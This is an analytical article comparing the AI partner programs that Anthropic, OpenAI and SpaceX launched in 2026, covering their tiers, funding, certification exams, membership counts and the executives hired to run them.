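# SpaceX's Grok partner network compared with Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner programs of 2026

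## How AI developers sell to companies through partners

A partner program is a vendor's formal scheme of ranks, training, money and rules for outside firms that sell, install or extend its products. Those firms are collectively called the channel. Makers of business software have run partner programs for decades. In 2026, three developers of large AI models started their own within eight months of each other: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and SpaceX, whose SpaceX Super Intelligence business (SpaceXSI, formerly xAI) makes Grok.

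- March 12, 2026: Anthropic launched the Claude Partner Network and committed $100 million to it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic commits $100M to Claude Partner Network* (2026).
- June 14, 2026: OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Partner Network with $150 million of funding, and opened it the following month.
- October 22, 2026: SpaceX opened a program for firms that work with Grok, which it set out in SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026).

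### Three routes to a customer

A company can buy access to one of these models directly from the developer, whose own sales staff negotiate the contract and which sends the bill. An Anthropic customer, for example, pays either a subscription for its employees or a metered charge for the work its own software sends to the model. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, traced Anthropic's income to those two sources.

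A business can also buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which rents out computing and sells AI developers' models to its own customers. A retailer that already runs its systems on Amazon's cloud can add Claude to the same account and pay for it on the same bill, often under terms its lawyers and security staff have already approved. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The convenience of buying this way probably explains much of that growth.

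A company can also bring in a partner. This route is usually combined with one of the others, because the partner supplies the work and someone else supplies the model. Under Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement*, joining the network doesn't give a firm the right to resell Claude, so a customer that hires a member normally still needs a contract for the model itself. OpenAI's program is broader, and the trade news site Channel Dive listed enterprise resellers among the firms it is for. A reseller buys a product and sells it at a markup, so its customer may deal with a single supplier for everything.

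A single purchase can go through a cloud provider and also involve a partner. The share of sales that clouds handle therefore overlaps with the share that partners help with, so adding the two would count some sales twice.

### Why developers want partners and customers want help

Anthropic had about 5,300 staff, by Rijo's account, and took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or roughly $3 million per employee. Each new customer requires not only more computing but also people to fit the model into its systems, often for months, and preferably people who know its industry. Accenture, one of the largest firms that do this work, is training 30,000 of its staff on Claude, more than five times Anthropic's workforce, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026). A developer that hired on that scale would take on a consulting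 firm's payroll and still lack the older firms' relationships with their clients.

Anthropic has made much the same argument to investors about cloud providers. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, 龙's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, described a draft of the company's share prospectus obtained by Reuters. In the draft, Anthropic counted the cloud providers' large sales forces as an advantage because they reach existing customers on a scale that a single organization would struggle to match directly.

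Customers have a different problem, which is getting from a trial to daily use. In a trial, a few dozen employees might use a model on sample documents for a month while a colleague checks the answers by hand. For daily use, the company has to connect the model to its records, limit what each employee can see through it, measure how often it errs, decide who is responsible for its errors, train the staff and watch the cost. Tony Olzak, chief technology officer of the American integrator Trace3, told the trade magazine CRN that between a prototype and full-scale use "there are a million problems that have to be solved" (Millward, 2026, *Anthropic’s Corfield On AI Skills, Partner Growth, Enterprise Adoption*). Kelly Yeh, who runs a smaller firm in Virginia, said that clients most often ask him how to keep their private data from leaking out (Kovar, 2026, *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*).

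OpenAI went further at its June launch, claiming that large companies are no longer limited by the models' capability but by the work of choosing uses, rebuilding routines and connecting systems. Everyone quoted here sells that work or profits from it, so their statements are weak evidence of how wide the gap is between what the models can do and what companies get from them. Anthropic and OpenAI have together committed $250 million to partners, which is better evidence that they believe the gap exists, since they would have little reason to spend that money if customers managed well alone.

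Some customers also want a firm that does not depend on a single model. Scott Blahauvietz, who heads AI sales at the Chicago integrator Ahead, told Kovar that nearly every enterprise is weighing several vendors, and that some keep changing course because they expect the models to go on overtaking one another. An integrator that works with more than one developer can help a client switch, which a developer's own sales staff have no reason to do.

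### The kinds of partner

Consultancies such as Bain and BCG sell advice. They study where a model would save or earn a client money, redesign the work around it, and charge for their consultants' time. OpenAI gives the example of Agilent, an instrument maker that is working with BCG and OpenAI to spread AI across its business.

Systems integrators fit software into a customer's existing systems. The largest, such as Accenture, are called global systems integrators. An integrator earns a fee for the installation and often a recurring fee for running the system afterwards, a service known as managed services. Blahauvietz told Kovar that such a job has an Amazon cloud account as its base, AI tools from several suppliers on top of it, and then Ahead's consulting and, for some customers, its managed services.

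Accenture and many of its rivals do both advising and installing, and the developers do not insist on separating the two. SpaceXSI groups consultancies and integrators as "Transformation Partners". The main conditions in Anthropic's *Join the Claude Partner Network* are ten or more employees and a business in consulting, implementation or managed services.

Independent software vendors (ISVs) sell their own programs and connect them to the AI developer's product. A maker of accounting software, for example, might write a plugin that lets Grok read a customer's ledgers. The vendor earns its money from its own subscriptions and hopes the connection will win or keep subscribers. If its accounting program also calls the model in the background, the vendor pays the AI developer for that usage and is a customer as well as a partner. SpaceXSI's program has a branch for these firms called "Marketplace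 Partners". Anthropic instead directs firms that build products on Claude to its API, the interface through which their programs call the model.

Any of these firms may also earn money from the AI developer. Channel Dive reported in June that Anthropic rewards partners that bring it new business, and that its partner portal shows them their referrals and commissions.

### The parts of a partner program

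A tier is a rank that a partner earns by meeting requirements, and it comes with benefits. All three AI developers use three main tiers. Vendors use tiers to decide which partners get the attention of a small staff, and to push partners toward the activities that count toward a higher tier. Partners can use a high tier to advertise themselves. Anthropic, for instance, publishes each firm's standing in a directory that customers can search.

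How a customer should interpret a partner's rank depends on what the vendor counts. Anthropic counts trained people, customer deployments in daily use and published customer stories, and it rewards referrals separately. OpenAI includes sales performance, so its rank reflects both the partner's skill and its usefulness to OpenAI, which the customer cannot easily separate.

Individual consultants earn certifications by passing the vendor's exam, and a customer can check the credential before the work starts. Partners need certified staff to reach higher tiers and win bids. The vendor gets fewer botched installations and a workforce that knows its product better than it knows a rival's. Steve Corfield, who runs Anthropic's partner business, told Millward that enterprises will need millions of trained people and that this workforce "barely exists today".

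AI certifications go out of date quickly. Colleen Kapase, who leads OpenAI's partner program, told CRN in *OpenAI Unveils Partner Program, $150M Investment; Channel Chief Sees ‘Massive Opportunity’ Ahead* that major releases now arrive every six weeks, so a consultant can no longer certify in January and sell on that knowledge all year. Anthropic addresses this by counting only people who hold a current certification and have used Claude in the past 90 days.

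A specialization is a credential that a partner firm earns in one product or area. OpenAI's list includes cybersecurity and Codex, its coding tool. The vendor can use specializations to send difficult jobs to firms that have done similar work, and a smaller partner can stand out in one field without matching Accenture's headcount. Kapase described earning a specialization as the first condition for rising in rank in OpenAI's program.

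In co-selling, the vendor's and the partner's sales staff work together on the same customer. The partner knows the customer's business and who approves its budgets, while the vendor knows the product and what is coming next. Kapase put "selling" in quotation marks and described it as planning with the customer how its business should change. Anthropic also works with partners beyond the sale, placing its own technical staff in the teams of some top-tier partners.

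Co-selling requires trust, because a partner that tells the vendor about a promising customer may lose that customer to the vendor. Competition between a vendor and its own partners is called channel conflict. It is a real risk here because the AI developers employ forward deployed engineers, who do installation work inside customers' organizations. The usual remedy is deal registration, in which the partner records the prospect with the vendor in exchange for some protection against rivals for the same sale. Anthropic's *Services Partner Special. The CPN Services Program, end to end* (2026), a recorded briefing for partners, covers deal registration, co-selling and marketing money.

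That marketing money is called market development funds, or MDF. The vendor pays for some of a partner's marketing, such as a seminar for hospital managers or an advertising campaign in one country. The partner finds customers at lower cost, and the vendor reaches places where it has no staff. Vendors also help pay for the work itself. Kapase listed "cost offsetting" for service delivery among the uses of OpenAI's $150 million, and Corfield said that Anthropic's $100 million pays for things like proofs of concept, which are small installations that test an idea before the customer commits to it. It is risky for a partner to budget around such payments, since Anthropic's network agreement guarantees no benefits and allows Anthropic to reclaim one from a firm that was not eligible.

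Vendor money also gives an adviser a reason to favor the vendor. When the customer is a government body, Anthropic's agreement requires a partner that recommends Anthropic's services to keep the benefits from influencing its advice, and to disclose them in writing before using them on the project. A private company that hires an integrator to help it choose between Claude and Grok has the same reason to ask whether any vendor is also paying the integrator.

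### One sale, step by step

The following sale and its amounts are invented, except for the cloud provider's 16% share. That figure comes from 龙's report, which cites a Reuters calculation that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's sales through their clouds in 2025.

A bank wants a model to help its staff answer questions about loans. It already rents computing from a cloud provider, so it buys the model there and expects to use $1 million worth a year. It hires an integrator to connect the model to its loan records, test it and train the staff. Before the bank commits, the integrator builds a proof of concept for one branch, and the AI developer pays part of the cost.

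| Who pays | Who receives | How much | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Cloud provider | $1,000,000 a year | Use of the model |
| Cloud provider | AI developer | $840,000 a year | The bank's payment, less the 16% share |
| Bank | Integrator | $2,000,000 once | Installation, testing and training |
| Bank | Integrator | $300,000 a year from the second year | Running the system |
| AI developer | Integrator | $100,000 once | Part of the proof of concept |

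The bank spends $3 million in the first year. The integrator receives $2.1 million, including the developer's contribution, while the developer keeps $740,000 and the cloud provider $160,000. The developer must still pay someone, quite possibly the same cloud provider, for the computing that runs the model. If the developer follows Anthropic's accounting as 龙 describes it, it records the bank's full $1 million as revenue and the cloud provider's $160,000 as a marketing cost.

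No money passes from the integrator to the developer. The integrator can count the bank toward its partner tier, and may receive a referral payment if it brought the bank in. If the bank had bought the model directly, the developer would have kept the $160,000, but its own staff would have had to find the bank, negotiate terms and collect payment.

Over five years of steady usage, the developer overtakes the integrator. The bank spends $8.2 million, of which the developer keeps $4.1 million, the integrator $3.3 million and the cloud provider $800,000. The developer's income depends on the bank's staff still using the model in the fifth year, while the integrator collects most of its money in the first. If the staff stop using the system after twelve months, the integrator will have collected $2.1 million and the developer $740,000. The developer therefore has good reason to rank its partners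 by how many of their customers use the model daily, and to help pay for a proof of concept that might show early on whether staff will use the system.

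## Anthropic's Claude Partner Network

Anthropic announced the Claude Partner Network in March 2026 at its first partner summit, in Carlsbad, California. Steve Corfield, who runs the program, joined Anthropic in November 2025 after nearly 11 years at the business software company Salesforce, where his head of partnerships had also spent about 15 years. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Channel Dive that with the program Anthropic was doing what "every maturing enterprise software vendor eventually does".

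Eight days before the launch, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which stopped contractors from using Claude in direct work for the department. Anthropic had sued over the label. Corfield said the label was narrow and left most customers unaffected, according to CRN's *Anthropic Pours $100 Million Into Claude Partner Network In Channel Push*.

### What the $100 million buys

The $100 million was for 2026, and Anthropic called it an initial sum. CRN reported that Anthropic promised "a significant portion" would go directly to partners for training, sales support, joint campaigns and events, and help with customer installations. Anthropic also planned to increase its partner staff fivefold, including engineers who join partners on live customer deals and architects who help plan the more complicated installations. It also gave partners the sales playbooks its own salespeople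 use and a starter kit for modernizing old software, work that large companies often outsource.

The joint marketing includes hands-on workshops on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic offers marketing money to partners that run them, and supplies the playbook, giveaways and support on the day. Partners hope the workshops will lead to installation work, and Anthropic hopes to gain users.

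By August the money was also going into customers' projects. Corfield told Millward that it pays for proofs of concept, minimum viable products (basic first versions that a customer can put to real use) and a customer investment fund. He said the fund is meant to speed up the work and show customers that Anthropic will invest alongside its partners.

Anthropic's announcements don't divide the $100 million among these uses. Split evenly among the roughly 42,000 firms that had registered by August, it would come to about $2,400 each, so it can make a difference only to the firms that Anthropic selects. It is also small compared with the fees that Anthropic pays its sales channels. Haranas (2026) reported in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* that those fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic later committed a separate $100 million to a residency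 for forward deployed engineers.

### The services track and its tiers

The network had little formal structure until June 3, when Anthropic added the services track, a set of tiers for firms that advise on Claude and install it. New members start at an entry level called Registered, and Anthropic counts a firm as a full partner only from Select upward. Anthropic published these minimum requirements:

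| Tier | Certified people | Customers using Claude in production | Public customer stories | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | A commitment to reach 10 | None | None | None |
| Select | 10 | 2 in the past 12 months | 1 | None |
| Preferred | 100 | 15 | 3 | None |
| Global Premier | 1,000 | 100, across three or more regions | 15 | Joint business plan with named executive sponsors |

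Some press coverage uses other names for the same tiers. CRN's *Anthropic Targets Enterprise AI Growth With Services Partner Track, Outcome-Based Incentives* called the top two Elite and Premier.

Global Premier requires 100 times as many certified people as Select, 50 times as many customers and 15 times as many public customer stories. The top tier is therefore mostly a measure of size. As Anthropic points out, a ten-person firm and a global consultancy face the same requirements, but the ten-person firm has to certify its entire staff to reach Select and would have to hire 90 more people to reach Preferred. Karl Kadon, Anthropic's global head of partner experience, told CRN that the tiers don't necessarily differ in proficiency, and that a firm's reach and its ability to invest alongside Anthropic also matter. A customer with a small, difficult job would learn more from a firm's published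 customer stories than from its tier. Anthropic plans to add specializations by industry and use.

Corfield says Anthropic judges partners on certified staff, customer deployments, the quality of those deployments, and public references. The June requirements set thresholds for all of these except quality. In August he was still describing quality to Millward partly as a question of how to "bring in things like a customer success score".

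For now, the track uses public customer stories in place of a measure of quality, and they are a poor substitute. A partner can choose which customers to ask, and dissatisfied customers are unlikely to volunteer. A firm could therefore reach the top tier with 15 satisfied customers out of 100. Patience praised the track's "verifiable metrics" for avoiding the hollow credentials that other vendors hand out, but the numbers Anthropic checks for each firm every quarter mainly measure volume.

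Anthropic promotes firms on January 1 and July 1, with an extra review on October 1 in the first year. It demotes them only on December 31, after 90 days' notice and a chance to catch up. Anthropic presents this timetable as something a firm can plan around, which matters to a consultancy deciding whether to put a thousand people through an exam. But under the network agreement, Anthropic alone decides a new member's tier, and it can change or end any part of the program at any time, effective as soon as it posts the new terms. A member's only remedy for a harmful change is to leave.

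Anthropic has already used some of that freedom. Accenture, Deloitte and PwC were in the top tier in June, although Kadon expected the first group of firms to earn their ranks around October. Under the published rules, new applicants start at Registered, yet the consultancy Bain entered at the highest rank, according to the full title of Anthropic's *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network*. These firms may well have met the thresholds or come close, but a smaller firm working its way up cannot assume that every firm above it took the same route.

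### Rewards for referrals and results

A firm that brings Anthropic a new customer earns referral credit and deal protection, but these do not affect its tier. Anthropic keeps referrals separate from tiers so that firms that are good at installing Claude do not also have to be good at selling it, and firms that specialize in getting customers to use Claude daily can move up early.

Kadon wanted to go further and pay for results. In June he told CRN that Anthropic was designing an incentive, due later in the year, for deployments that materially improve a customer's results. "I don't want to reward inputs", he said. Anthropic's June briefing for partners lists a "Frontier incentive", which may be the same scheme. When it announced the services track, Anthropic also promised rewards that grow with a partner's deployments.

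Anthropic's public announcements don't give rates for any of this or define a result. Those details are in a program guide that members can read in the Partner Hub, Anthropic's online portal for partners. If Anthropic pays according to how much a customer uses Claude, partners will have a reason to build systems that use it more than the job requires. Paying for money saved or work completed would avoid that problem, but someone would have to measure the savings, and both the partner and the customer's project manager would have reasons to overstate them. Kadon's principle also fits badly with the tiers, since their first requirement, the number of certified people, is an input rather than a result.

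### Software vendors

Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network* page offers independent software vendors a "Powered by Claude" directory of businesses that use the model in their products, and a catalog of connectors, which let Claude work with outside tools and databases through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). These vendors have no tiered track of their own, so neither a directory listing nor a connector earns them a rank.

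### The certifications

The program started with one exam, Claude Certified Architect: Foundations. In July Anthropic added three more, which it described in *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work*.

| Exam | Audience | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Associate: Foundations | Anyone who works on Claude projects, including non-technical staff | $99 |
| Developer: Foundations | Engineers who build applications with Claude | $125 |
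| Architect: Foundations | Designers of systems in which Claude carries out tasks with tools | $125 |
| Architect: Professional | Experienced designers of systems for large companies | $175 |

Only employees of member firms can take the four exams. Firms at Select or above pay half price, and Global Premier firms paid nothing until August 31. Each exam is in English and lasts two hours, and candidates may not use notes or an AI assistant. All the questions are multiple choice. Some have more than one right answer, and many are built around a short scenario. Anthropic reports results on a scale from 100 to 1,000, and the pass mark for each exam is 720. Someone who fails must wait 14 days before a second attempt, and longer before each later attempt.

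Since June 30, the education company Pearson has run the exams at its test centers or online, checking each candidate's identity and supervising the session. Corfield has also announced a Professional exam for developers, due by the end of the year, and training on Claude Security, according to Millward (2026) in *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion*.

In March, earning the certificate did not affect a firm's rank in the program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Certified Architect*, a set of answers for the first candidates. By June, the first requirement for every tier was a minimum number of certified staff.

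### Whether a certificate proves safe deployment

Corfield told Millward that Anthropic wants its certifications to become "the proof that somebody can deploy AI safely", and that they are already "the passport". Some exams support this claim better than others.

The Associate exam covers writing prompts, checking what Claude produces and using AI responsibly in everyday work, according to the exam-preparation firm Tutorials Dojo (2026). A person can do all three without being able to build a secure system.

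An unofficial study site, *Claude Certified Architect — Foundations Certification Exam Guide*, lists five subject areas for the older architect exam, including architecture (27% of the exam) and tools (18%). None is named for security or safety, though the exam does cover when a system should stop, how it should handle errors and when it should pass a decision to a person, all of which make accidents less likely. It was the only exam until July, so the first 10,000 certified people had all passed a test with no section on safety.

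Corfield's claim is strongest for the Professional exam, where governance, safety and risk management make up one of seven areas. Tutorials Dojo's *CCAR-P Claude Certified Architect Professional Study Guide* (2026) puts that area at 14% of the exam, and a study guide by De Vos puts it at 16% in a newer version. Candidates need to know how to set limits on what a system may do, which decisions a person should approve, and how to comply with laws such as the European Union's GDPR on personal data and America's HIPAA on health records.

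Security also comes up in integration, the largest area, where candidates look for weak login controls and for tools with more access than their task requires. Tutorials Dojo also lists prompt injection among the risks to study, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page so that the model follows them instead of its user's.

This is a sensible syllabus, but passing even the Professional exam doesn't prove that a candidate can build a safe system. Candidates pick answers to questions about safe design, and no examiner watches them build anything. Anthropic's guidance for candidates mentions a single pass mark for the whole exam and no minimum for any area. A candidate who got every governance question wrong could still answer about 84% of the exam correctly, which might well be enough to pass.

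A certificate lasts 12 months. Holders can then extend it for another year through a free, open-book online assessment with unlimited attempts. If the exam changes substantially, Anthropic may require holders to pass the current version.

Anthropic's own claims for its certification vary in strength. *Claude Certified Architect*, the public page for the Professional credential, says that holders can "apply governance and responsible deployment practices", and the only condition for the credential is passing the exam. *Certification policies*, which candidates accept, says that a certification "isn't a guarantee of your skills". Any cautious examining body would include such a disclaimer, but it describes a two-hour multiple-choice test more accurately than Corfield does.

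Under the network agreement, Anthropic can immediately expel a partner for breaking its usage policy in a way that creates a safety or security risk. If a third party sues Anthropic over a partner's project, the partner must defend Anthropic and pay any award, except to the extent that Anthropic directly caused the harm. The agreement caps most claims between the two at $50,000, but the cap doesn't apply to this obligation. A partner therefore has a strong financial reason to install Claude carefully, regardless of which exams its staff have passed.

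A customer can learn little from a partner's tier about which exams its staff have passed. The published requirements call for people with "a current Anthropic certification", without distinguishing among the four certifications. A firm could apparently reach 1,000 certified people mostly with Associates, whose exam is for everyday users. A bank or hospital should ask which exam each member of the proposed team has passed and what that person has built since.

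### Counting the people and the firms

The number of certified people grew about fifteenfold in four months.

| Date in 2026 | Certified people | Organizations with certified people |
|---|---|---|
| June 3 | Over 10,000 | Not published |
| July | Over 36,000 | Over 1,300 |
| August 31 | About 75,000 | Nearly 2,000 |
| September 30 | Over 150,000 | Over 4,000 |

The first three rows come from Anthropic's announcements and from Corfield's interviews with Millward. The last row comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, which Haranas quotes. It is the most reliable because a company can be sued for false statements in a prospectus.

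Part of the growth reflects real demand for the skill. Corfield told Millward about an event in Bengaluru that was meant to certify 5,000 people and had a waiting list of 29,000. The program's rules probably explain much of the rest, especially the doubling in September. Firms that wanted a promotion at the October 1 review needed their people certified by then. Global Premier firms also had until August 31 to register staff for free, and because Anthropic sets no deadline for taking an exam after registration, many of those people could have taken it in September. Haranas reported that the integrator Caylent went from about 100 certifications to more than 1,300 within the year, after its chief executive told Anthropic she wanted to lead the field.

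Large firms will supply most of the certifications. In July, ten of them, including Accenture, PwC and Capgemini, pledged about 200,000 in total. Accenture alone promised 50,000 certified people.

Other figures in circulation count certifications or completed training rather than certified people. Anthropic had issued about 85,000 certifications by the end of August, ten thousand more than the number of people who held them, because one person can pass several exams. More than 400,000 people had completed some Claude training by July, but training requires no supervised exam. Certificates from the March launch don't expire until March 2027, so the total has had little chance to fall. Because of the 90-day usage rule, the number that counts toward ranks is probably lower than 150,000.

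Counts of firms are easier to misread, because membership is free and registrations mostly measure interest. More than 40,000 firms had applied by June, and Corfield put registrations at about 42,000 in August. Fewer than 2,000 of those registered, or under 5%, had even one certified person at the time. The 4,000 organizations in the prospectus would be a little under 10% of August's registrations, and many of them may still have fewer than the ten people they need for Select.

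## OpenAI's Partner Network and the executives hired to run it

OpenAI announced its Partner Network on June 14, 2026, at its first partner summit, in San Francisco. The program opened on July 15, according to CRN's *OpenAI’s Inaugural Partner Network Is Officially Live; What Partners Need To Know*.

OpenAI wanted partners because it had realized that bringing AI into a whole enterprise means changing how the business works, which the big consultancies know how to do, Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner told Channel Dive. Alex Smith of the Futurum Group told the publication that Anthropic was catching up quickly among business customers and that OpenAI would need a stronger set of partners to win outright. In a survey by the research firm Omdia, fewer than one in five partners felt ready to succeed in AI.

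### How a firm gets in

OpenAI screens applicants and asks them for much more at the start than Anthropic does. On its public program page, OpenAI asks firms to describe their capabilities, technical expertise and customer experience before it considers them for membership. Engineers at Infinum, a software company that was admitted, assembled examples of systems in daily use, technical documentation and proof that the firm could deliver.

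Kapase told CRN in June that the program was "a quality versus quantity game", and OpenAI set no target for the number of firms (CRN, *OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners*). About 2,500 had joined by November 18, according to *OpenAI Partner Network Hits 2,500 Partners And 300K Badges* (Haranas, 2026). It is fairer to compare that figure with the roughly 4,000 organizations that have at least one person certified on Claude than with Anthropic's 42,000 registrations. The comparison is still rough, because a firm can certify one employee more easily than it can show a record of finished work.

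The screening doesn't exclude small specialists. Kapase said that AI-only companies of 100 to 150 people belong in the network as much as the large consultancies do, according to CRN's *OpenAI’s New Partner Network*.

### Select, Advanced and Elite

OpenAI ranks its partners, from lowest to highest, as Select, Advanced or Elite. It uses four criteria: sales performance, technical capability, co-selling and deployment experience. Kapase explained three of them to CRN:

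- **Technical capability:** A firm must earn at least one specialization before it can move up.
- **Co-selling:** OpenAI counts the sales opportunities that a partner's staff and its own staff work on together.
- **Deployment:** OpenAI counts the installation projects a partner has done. Kapase called deployment the most important criterion.

She did not say how OpenAI measures sales performance. It could mean the revenue a partner brings in, the number of licenses it resells or how much its customers use the models, and each measure would favor a different kind of firm. Elite partners must also send staff to OpenAI's headquarters for training by its forward deployed engineers.

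Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't publish how many deals, projects or trained people each tier requires. Kapase told Haranas that the requirements were probably the highest she had ever seen, but also that partners were "just blowing through them". Both could be true if OpenAI admits unusually well-prepared firms. Without the thresholds, customers can't tell even roughly how many projects an Advanced partner has completed.

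The audit and advisory firm KPMG (2026) called itself an Elite Partner on July 21, six days after the program opened. It can hardly have done the necessary work in that time, so OpenAI must have counted earlier projects or granted the rank as part of a wider agreement. Anthropic did something similar when it admitted Bain at its highest tier. Among smaller firms, the New York consultancy Eliza is an Advanced partner. Enlighten Designs, a software company founded in Hamilton, New Zealand, in 1998, became a Select partner in October, as Sugue (2026) reported in *Enlighten Designs named OpenAI Select Partner in NZ*.

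Two of the four criteria concern selling, and a partner can meet the co-selling requirement only if OpenAI's salespeople agree to work with it. OpenAI advertised for someone to lead its co-selling team in the Americas, which would work with its "most strategic partners", including cloud providers, global systems integrators, technology partners and consulting firms. The leader would be responsible for revenue, so the team will probably spend its time on the largest contracts, which would make it harder for a firm the size of Enlighten Designs to advance in the program.

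By contrast, Eliza's chief executive, Stephen Garden, told Haranas that the firm had signed about 50 clients in 2026 and was working with OpenAI on another 100. But Eliza builds only on OpenAI's technology and was among the first partners OpenAI announced, so few other small firms can expect the same attention.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI ranks partners without measuring how well their installations work. Kapase expects to add customer satisfaction data "over time".

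### Specializations and competencies

In June, Kapase named four specializations a firm could earn: Codex, cybersecurity, agent transformation and the API. She said OpenAI needed them because its product was developing in many directions, so partners had to choose an area and "go deep".

OpenAI added 18 competencies in November. Four cover product areas and 14 cover industries, according to *OpenAI Channel Chief*, an interview with Kapase (Haranas, 2026). The industry competencies fill a gap. A hospital that wants to connect a model to its patient records has little use for a partner's Codex specialization and more use for evidence that the partner has worked in health care.

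A competency is worth much more to a customer if it rests on completed projects than if the firm chose it from a list. Kapase said that partners can now "declare" their expertise, which sounds like self-description. She added that OpenAI looks at where it is selling and deploying with partners, to help its sales staff and customers see who is an expert in what. Customers should ask a partner which projects support its competency.

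The four product competencies also seem to overlap with the June specializations. Kapase mentioned cybersecurity and agents in both interviews. OpenAI may have renamed some of the older credentials or based the new ones on them.

### Badges

OpenAI offers about 15 badges for individuals, some for sales and some for technical work, in subjects such as building agents, cybersecurity and ChatGPT, according to Haranas. Infinum's partnerships director, for example, became a certified "OpenAI Consultative Solutions Practitioner". The name and his job suggest a credential for advising clients, so the total number of badges awarded includes some held by people who don't build anything.

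CRN's coverage makes badges easy to confuse with the credentials that firms earn, because Haranas compared them to partner specializations. Garden called them OpenAI's equivalent of certifications, which fits better because Eliza alone has about 500 badges, far more than the number of specializations OpenAI offers.

### From 300,000 people to 300,000 badges

In its June announcement, OpenAI said it aimed to train 300,000 "certified consultants" by the end of 2026, and Kapase told CRN that the company was looking "to certify 300,000 individuals". Haranas (2026), *OpenAI Hires Former AWS Partner Sales Leader To Drive AI Channel Growth*, reported the same target on October 22.

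On November 18, Haranas described it as a goal of 300,000 badges. He dated it to the start of the year, five months before OpenAI announced it. Kapase told him that OpenAI would "blow through" the number that month, and Haranas reported on November 23 that partners had earned 300,000 badges.

It isn't clear that OpenAI changed the target. In the passage Haranas quotes, Kapase says "300,000" without saying whether he means people or badges, and "badges" is Haranas's word. Haranas may have misdescribed a target that still refers to people, or OpenAI may have begun counting badges because that number is larger. Either way, CRN has reported progress only in badges, which doesn't show that OpenAI has certified 300,000 people.

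The number of people depends on how many badges each holder has:

| Average badges per holder | People holding 300,000 badges |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 |
| 1.13 | About 265,000 |
| 2 | 150,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 |
| 15 | 20,000 |

The first and last rows are the limits if there are 15 badges. The second uses Anthropic's ratio at the end of August, when about 75,000 people held 85,000 certifications. OpenAI's ratio is probably higher. Most of Anthropic's four exams were new at the time, so few people had time to pass several. OpenAI offers almost four times as many credentials, and Kapase wants partners to train continuously as new products come out. Consultants who do this collect more badges, so the total can rise while the number of consultants stays the same.

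OpenAI's June target was to certify 300,000 people, so 300,000 badges would meet it only if nobody held more than one. If holders average 1.5 badges, OpenAI needs to issue 450,000. Kapase's prediction suggests that the total will go well past 300,000, so OpenAI may still certify 300,000 people by the end of the year. It could show whether it has met the target by publishing the number of people with at least one badge.

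Because one person can hold several badges, 300,000 badges doesn't mean that OpenAI has twice as many trained people as Anthropic, which reported more than 150,000 certified people at the end of September. If OpenAI's badge holders average more than two each, it has fewer trained people than Anthropic. The sources also differ in weight, since Anthropic's number comes from a share prospectus and OpenAI's from interviews with the executive responsible for the program.

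The badges show that partners are spending a lot of working time learning OpenAI's products. Firms average 120 badges each, and Eliza's 500 is about four times that. As with Anthropic's certifications, most of the total probably comes from a few very large members such as Accenture, so it is a poor guide to a typical partner.

### What the $150 million pays for

In June, Kapase said that the $150 million would go to training, marketing and part of the cost of installations. In November, she told Haranas that OpenAI was funding proofs of concept, hackathons at customers' offices, and work after the sale, including building agents and getting a customer's staff to use what it had bought.

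In her other November interview, Kapase gave a reason for paying for work after the sale. She told Haranas that many people assume ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's subscription product for office staff, will just work once a company has bought it. In her view, someone has to train the users, connect the right applications and help people change how they work. A company whose employees never open the product is unlikely to renew, so OpenAI can recover some of this spending through renewals it would otherwise lose.

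If OpenAI divided its $150 million evenly, each of the 2,500 partners would get $60,000. Anthropic's $100 million comes to $25,000 for each organization with certified staff. OpenAI is unlikely to divide the money evenly, though, and $60,000 would not pay for much of a large installation. Kapase confirmed that more funding will follow in 2027, but Haranas reported no amount.

### Who built the program and who joined later

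OpenAI staffed the program largely with people from Google and Amazon, which also sell its models through their cloud services. The table also lists Brian McCarthy, who came from SpaceX to run OpenAI's worldwide sales.

| Executive | Former post | Post at OpenAI | Public by (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleen Kapase | Google Cloud, head of global partner programs | Vice president, strategic global partnerships and ecosystems | April 21 |
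| Philip Larson | Google Cloud, managing director of its partner network | Senior director, OpenAI Partner Network | July 13 |
| Dali Rajic | Wiz (owned by Google), president and chief operating officer | Chief revenue officer | August 13 |
| Brian McCarthy | SpaceX, president of global revenue and worldwide field operations | Vice president, worldwide sales | September 17 |
| Brian Kane | Google Cloud, head of global partner development | Director, cloud partnerships | September 29 |
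| Ignacio Guillen | AWS, senior leader of partner sales for commercial accounts | Go-to-market partner director | October 22 |
| Jason Adae | AWS, head of partner sales for the UK and Ireland | Director of partnerships for Europe, the Middle East and Africa | November 6 |

Kapase is the only one of the executives whose move was public before OpenAI announced the program. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Taps Former Google Cloud Lead for Partnerships Role* (2026) reports that she left Google Cloud in March and disclosed her new job on April 21. OpenAI presented the tiers, the funding and the first partners 54 days later. CRN's *Channel Superstar Colleen Kapase Joins OpenAI To Lead ‘Epic’ Go-To-Market Model* reports that her first post about the job urged firms to build their businesses around OpenAI.

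Larson's role in designing the program is less clear. He made his move public a month after the announcement and two days before the program opened. Haranas (2026) reported in *OpenAI Hires Google Cloud Partner Director To ‘Shape And Scale’ Global Ecosystem* that his duties include the program's design, launch, tiers, incentives, training and badges. Unless he started well before he posted about the job, he arrived too late to choose the basic structure, but he had joined by the time the program opened and before the competencies followed in November.

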